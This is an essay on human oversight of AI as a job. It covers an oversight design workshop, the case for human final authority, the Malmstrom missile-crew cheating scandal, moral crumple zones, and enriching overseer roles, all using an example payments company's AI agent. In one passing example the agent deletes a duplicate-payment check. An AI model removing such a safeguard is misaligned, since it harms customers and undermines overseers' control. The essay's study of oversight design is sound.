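In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people to try oversight and then design a better version of it. The participants, aged 20 to 32, attended workshops in groups of three. Half were computer science students and half were psychology researchers, and all had graded tests before. Each person had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

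Most of the overseers started by grading every answer themselves. They soon found this impossible and frustrating, and some felt bored, tired or useless. One felt bad about looking mainly for points the AI should not have given, because every correction hurt a student. Another in the same group looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, could see whom the work was helping, and had a better time.

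The participants asked for a clear role, an understanding of how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people or with the AI. In a second session they drew interfaces on paper, with progress bars and a separate area for borderline cases. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade, because it drew them back into grading everything.

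Faas and colleagues turned these ideas into twelve design considerations, using a newer theory of work design called SMART. SMART shares much with Hackman and Oldham's theory but adds relationships and a tolerable workload.

Nobody has tested whether the designs work. The participants never used their paper interfaces to check anything, so the workshops don't show whether the designs help overseers catch errors or stay motivated after the first 20 minutes. Some of the requests might make oversight worse. One participant wanted to start with the grades the AI was least sure of, but that would leave confident errors until last, such as the payments agent's deletion of the duplicate-payment check. Several participants wanted a friendly AI colleague to discuss cases with, which Faas and colleagues warn could bias the overseer.

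### Leaving the final decision to a person

The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans argued in 2020 that an organization may do better by letting a person decide even when an AI would decide more accurately. People have more reason to put effort into finding out the facts when they have the final say, because their work may change nothing if the AI can overrule them. What they discover may be worth more than the accuracy the organization gives up.

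Miller (2020) applies the argument to hiring. An AI that ranks applications but leaves the choice to a manager gives the manager a reason to read them. Sometimes the organization does best with an AI whose recommendations the manager dislikes, because the manager then has to study the applications to argue for someone else. But authority makes people work harder for what they want, which may differ from what the organization wants. A manager might study the applications to justify hiring people who resemble them.

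This motive could survive in a society where nobody needs to earn, since it depends on caring about the decision, not on pay. But it weakens as the AI improves. Suppose that giving the payments overseers the final say leads them to catch an extra 40% of the agent's faults, but also to block 2% of its sound changes. The table shows the result for every 1,000 changes. This calculation is illustrative and does not come from Athey and her coauthors.

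| Share of changes that are faulty | Extra faults caught | Sound changes blocked | How many times worse a missed fault must be than a wrong block for authority to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 18 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 20 | 50 |

The table's figures depend on overseers investigating just as hard when faults become rare. If the extra effort fell in proportion to the error rate, authority would catch only an extra 0.4% of faults at an error rate of 0.1%, and a missed fault would have to be about 5,000 times worse than a wrong block for authority to be worthwhile. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because overseers who investigated less might also overrule the agent less.

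A double charge to thousands of customers could easily be 50 times worse than a delayed release. For a misspelled label on a button, the company should let the agent decide. The company can also make wrong blocks less harmful by letting each overseer pause a change until a second engineer has looked at it, rather than reject it for good. The overseer's investigation would still have an immediate effect, but a mistaken suspicion would delay the change by a day at most.

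### Nuclear missile crews and the perfect score

American nuclear missile crews have a very important job but very little to do. Pairs of Air Force officers sit in underground control centers around the clock, ready to carry out a launch order that has never come. In January 2014, the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had found the answers on officers' phones while looking into drug use.

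Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). A general reviewed 88 cases and confirmed 79, including officers who knew about the cheating but didn't report it. The pass mark was 90%, and none of the officers needed the answers to pass. But they felt they had to score 100%, and some commanders based promotions only on the scores, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). WFAE (2014) reported that many officers wanted to become instructors, which required perfect scores.

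The investigators found that commanders had tried to prevent every human error by watching daily operations closely and holding constant tests and inspections. This was unrealistic, and it was also unnecessary because the missile system has backups and relies on teamwork so that one person's slip does no harm. Officers believed that any mistake could end their careers, so they hid their weaknesses instead of working on them. Leaders also sent mixed messages about honesty. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, the investigation report described them as demanding high scores while quietly tolerating help for officers who might fall short.

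Lowther (2015), a member of the investigation team, traces the problem further back in *A year later*, to the years after the Cold War. The United States cut its nuclear forces and the Air Force focused on other wars, so missile officers began to think that nobody valued them and that their careers had no future. Years of staff cuts led to mistakes, which led to harsher inspections, which put more pressure on the remaining staff.

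*Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2014) reported warning signs from focus groups held at the three missile bases a year before the scandal. On average, launch officers, cooks and junior guards reported burnout. People complained of micromanagement, "useless tasks" and a culture of fear and perfectionism. However, participants had been asked for complaints, and most seemed to care about the mission. When the findings leaked, an Air Force spokesman pointed out that other surveys had far more participants. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *missileer burnout* notes that only 13 of those interviewed were launch officers.

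The Air Force removed nine of the base's leaders, and the wing commander resigned. It stopped recording test scores and noted only whether officers had passed. Exchange Monitor's *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal* reports that the pass mark stayed at 90%. By early 2015, an extra monthly simulator session had replaced the monthly test, and crews could make mistakes in it without losing their qualification. Crew commanders were to take more responsibility for training their deputies. Officers would spend three years on watch and then three as instructors or evaluators. The Air Force also moved $160 million to the missile force, bought new trucks, and cleaned control centers that nobody had scrubbed thoroughly since they were built.

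Most of the evidence that this worked is testimony from people inside the Air Force. Lowther went back after a year, interviewed more than 50 people and found a stark improvement, although some experienced officers feared that the next commander would move the money elsewhere. A squadron commander said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Cultural Change, 85 Feet Underground* that morale and performance had both risen once the intense inspections ended. A general quoted in the same magazine's *morale boost* also said morale had improved, but there had since been a drug investigation at another missile base.

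Independent evidence is scarce. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) found that the Defense Department had completed 165 of the 247 actions arising from 2014 reviews of its nuclear forces. The department had been using morale surveys to judge its progress with the guards who protect nuclear weapons, but GAO considered the surveys unreliable for this purpose because they had so many errors, gaps and missing responses. GAO did not assess the launch crews' surveys. None of these accounts compares crews' performance before and after the reforms, so the case is much better evidence of what went wrong than of how to fix it.

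### What carries over to AI oversight

If the payments company promoted overseers for catching every planted error, or paid them $400 for each catch, the overseers would have a reason to tell one another where the errors were. The company should instead set a passing score that a good overseer can reach without catching every error, and ignore differences above that score when deciding promotions. It should also hold practice sessions where mistakes have no consequences, so that overseers are willing to reveal what they don't understand.

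A company is also likely to respond to a missed fault by adding inspections, as the Air Force did. If overseers missed the fault because they had too little time, more inspections will leave them with even less.

Other parts of the missile-crew case don't apply to AI oversight. Missile crews follow an order exactly, whereas an overseer has to judge whether a machine is right. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was in a position more like an overseer's. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* recounts that in 1983 an early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear attack, and Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. Training people to follow every procedure perfectly might not produce that kind of judgment.

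The crews were also young officers at remote bases who needed promotion and could not simply resign. Volunteers with secure incomes could leave, so low morale might lead to vacancies before it led to cheating. But they might still cheat for status, because a perfect score could matter a great deal to someone who had no career to be proud of.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

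One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator in the control room showed that an important valve had closed when it was stuck open. The operators acted on that reading, yet much of the early blame fell on them rather than the control room's designers.

It isn't always clear that the operator had no control. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver could have braked. But Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's idea draws attention to how Uber had made the driver's lapse more likely and more dangerous, though it doesn't excuse the lapse.

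Sterz and colleagues' conditions help separate the two kinds of case. An overseer who has no time to read a change, or whose manager reverses every decision to block one, does not meet them.

Blaming people for what they can't control also makes them less careful. If an overseer will be blamed when a customer is charged twice, whether or not they read the code, they gain little by reading it. They gain more by keeping records they can use to defend themselves later, or by blocking anything unusual. Hallsworth notes that people feel less responsible when they feel they can't affect the outcome, even if their job title hasn't changed.

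The damage to recruitment could be worse. Experienced engineers are the most likely to notice that they would be blamed for outcomes they can't control, and if nobody needs the salary, they can turn the job down. The people who accept may not understand the risk, or may not mind approving work they haven't read. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured how the threat of blame affects who applies to oversee AI.

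The payments company can check whether its overseers have real power before anything goes wrong. It could record how often managers reverse a block, how long the agent takes to stop after someone presses the button, and how many changes people approve after reading for less than the planned 24 minutes. If managers reverse nine blocks in ten, either the overseers are poor judges or they have no real authority. A second engineer could review a sample of the reversals to find out which.

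### Adding real work to the role

Overseers could do several other things besides approving changes. Each can become make-work, meaning work whose result nobody uses.

| Addition | Evidence | Main cost | How it becomes make-work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating incidents | Little direct evidence; it provides a whole task and feedback | Days of skilled time per incident | Managers file the report and change nothing |
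| Setting rules and objectives | Workshop participants suggested it; untested | Slower decisions, and a risk that overseers favor their own views | The company treats the rules as advice |
| Probing the system for faults | Workshop participants found unusual cases more interesting; untested | Skilled time, and a safe copy of the system | Nobody repairs what the overseers find |
| Alternating between doing and checking | Manual work improved later monitoring in a flight simulator | People work more slowly than the agent | The company throws the work away |
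| Teaching | Part of the missile reforms, whose effects nobody isolated | Experienced people spend less time checking | There are too few recruits to teach |
| Seeing the results of interventions | Small experiments with fundraisers and radiologists | Tracing what each intervention prevented | Managers report only flattering stories |

Of the ways to increase effort, showing people the results of their work has the most direct evidence. In 2007, Adam Grant and colleagues arranged for a small group of university fundraisers to spend a few minutes with a student whose scholarship their calls had helped fund. A month later, the fundraisers were spending more than twice as long on the phone each week. But the study measured persistence in asking for donations, and the effect may not carry over to noticing faults when reading code.

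An experiment with radiologists is closer to oversight. In 2008, Yehonatan Turner and Irith Hadas-Halpern attached patients' photographs to their scans. Three months later, they showed the same radiologists some of the scans again without the photographs. The radiologists failed to report about 80% of the unexpected findings they had mentioned the first time. This figure probably exaggerates the effect of the photographs, because the researchers chose scans on which the radiologists had already noticed something, and the radiologists would have missed some of those findings on a second reading even with the photographs.

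The payments company could test each blocked change on a copy of its service, then tell the overseer who blocked it how many customers the change would have charged twice. It should also tell overseers when a block turned out to be unnecessary. If they heard only about their successes, they might start blocking too much.

Investigating incidents could give overseers a useful amount of work and still leave time for the rest of their job. The agent makes about 21 faulty changes a year. If the company discovered all of them and spent two working days investigating each, the team would need 336 hours a year, or 56 per overseer. The investigator would trace a fault from the agent's first decision to its effect on customers, which is as close to a whole task as oversight gets. To keep investigations from becoming a formality, a named manager should have to carry out each recommendation or explain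 publicly why not.

Probing suits people who miss writing code, because it involves inventing situations that the agent might handle badly. An overseer might try refunding a payment while the agent is releasing an update. The company could also ask overseers to create planted errors, a job already estimated at 336 hours a year. It would need to keep overseers from reviewing errors they made themselves, perhaps by exchanging errors with another company.

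Setting rules and objectives gives overseers more authority. One workshop participant suggested checking the AI's general grading policy instead of its individual grades. The payments overseers could similarly decide which kinds of change the agent may release without a person's approval. They know more than a randomly chosen panel about what could go wrong, but they have no special right to decide how many honest customers the company may inconvenience.

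Overseers get the fullest experience of a task when they alternate between checking the AI's work and doing the task themselves, but only if the company uses what they produce. Exercises in a copy of the service are good practice, though after five years they may feel like homework. The company could let overseers write some low-risk changes to the real service by hand and accept that this takes longer. If it wouldn't release even good results, it should tell overseers that the exercise is training.

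A small organization has less teaching for overseers to do. If each of the six overseers stays for six years, the team needs only one recruit a year. Several companies could run a school together, and overseers could spend a few years on review and then teach there, as missile officers do under the reforms.

These duties should replace some review time, because adding them on top could exhaust people. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers in which those who had to oversee AI heavily reported 12% more mental fatigue. The new duties are more interesting than reading code, so overseers might neglect the reading. The company should keep the minimum number of review shifts and watch whether unaided detection falls.

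### When the overseer knows the AI is better

These additions all depend on people having something to contribute. An AI may eventually investigate incidents, find faults and teach recruits better than any overseer, and the overseers will know this.

Hallsworth gives a strong reason to think the role would then feel empty: AI takes over judgment as well as manual work. Handloom weavers who lost their work to power looms could still tell good cloth from bad, and typesetters who moved to machines could still judge a page. But a radiologist who thinks of themselves as someone who interprets scans would spend the day watching a machine do it. Hallsworth suspects that some people in this position would challenge the AI out of boredom or resentment rather than because they thought it was wrong.

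The survival of human chess doesn't show that people can happily do what a machine does better, because chess players compete with other people and nobody else depends on their moves. Customers depend on an overseer's decisions, so an overseer whose interventions usually make things worse should, in good conscience, stop intervening. The company could preserve that person's sense of purpose only by hiding the figures that show the harm. Missile crews show that telling people their work is vital doesn't keep them motivated if everything else suggests that it isn't.

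An overseer can be worse than the AI and still be useful. Suppose an automated checker catches 80% of faults, an overseer working alone catches 45%, and each wrongly flags 5% of sound changes. If they rely on independent evidence and someone combines it well, Gan and Gan's method implies that together they would catch 90%, halving the number of faults the checker would miss alone. This would give the overseer an honest reason to take pride in the work. But in most experiments, people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone, so a company would have to show that its own overseers were an exception.

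Other reasons for having an overseer don't depend on accuracy. Somebody has to decide whose interests matter, and people may want a human to answer for a decision that harms them. One workshop participant said that "somebody should be responsible for the grade" and that it could not be the AI. An overseer who keeps a skill in reserve in case the checker fails may not feel useless, just as a lifeboat volunteer doesn't on a calm day, provided that failure is a real possibility and the overseer could help.

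The argument that overseers add independent evidence weakens as the checker improves. With a checker that had a sensitivity (d′) of 5, the same overseer would reduce missed faults from about 4 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. Few people would find that enough to make a career meaningful. The arguments about values, answerability and reserve skill could hold for longer, but they support a role in which overseers decide aims, hear complaints and train for failures, and do little routine approval of individual changes.

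No study has followed people who oversaw a clearly superior AI for years, so nobody knows how many would find such a role satisfying. The payments company could at least be honest with its overseers about how much they contribute. Each year it could show them how often they were right when they disagreed with the AI, and which faults would have reached customers without them. If their reviews of one kind of change had prevented nothing for several years, and tests with planted errors showed that they caught nothing the checker missed, the company should end those reviews and spend the time on practice or on decisions that still need a person.
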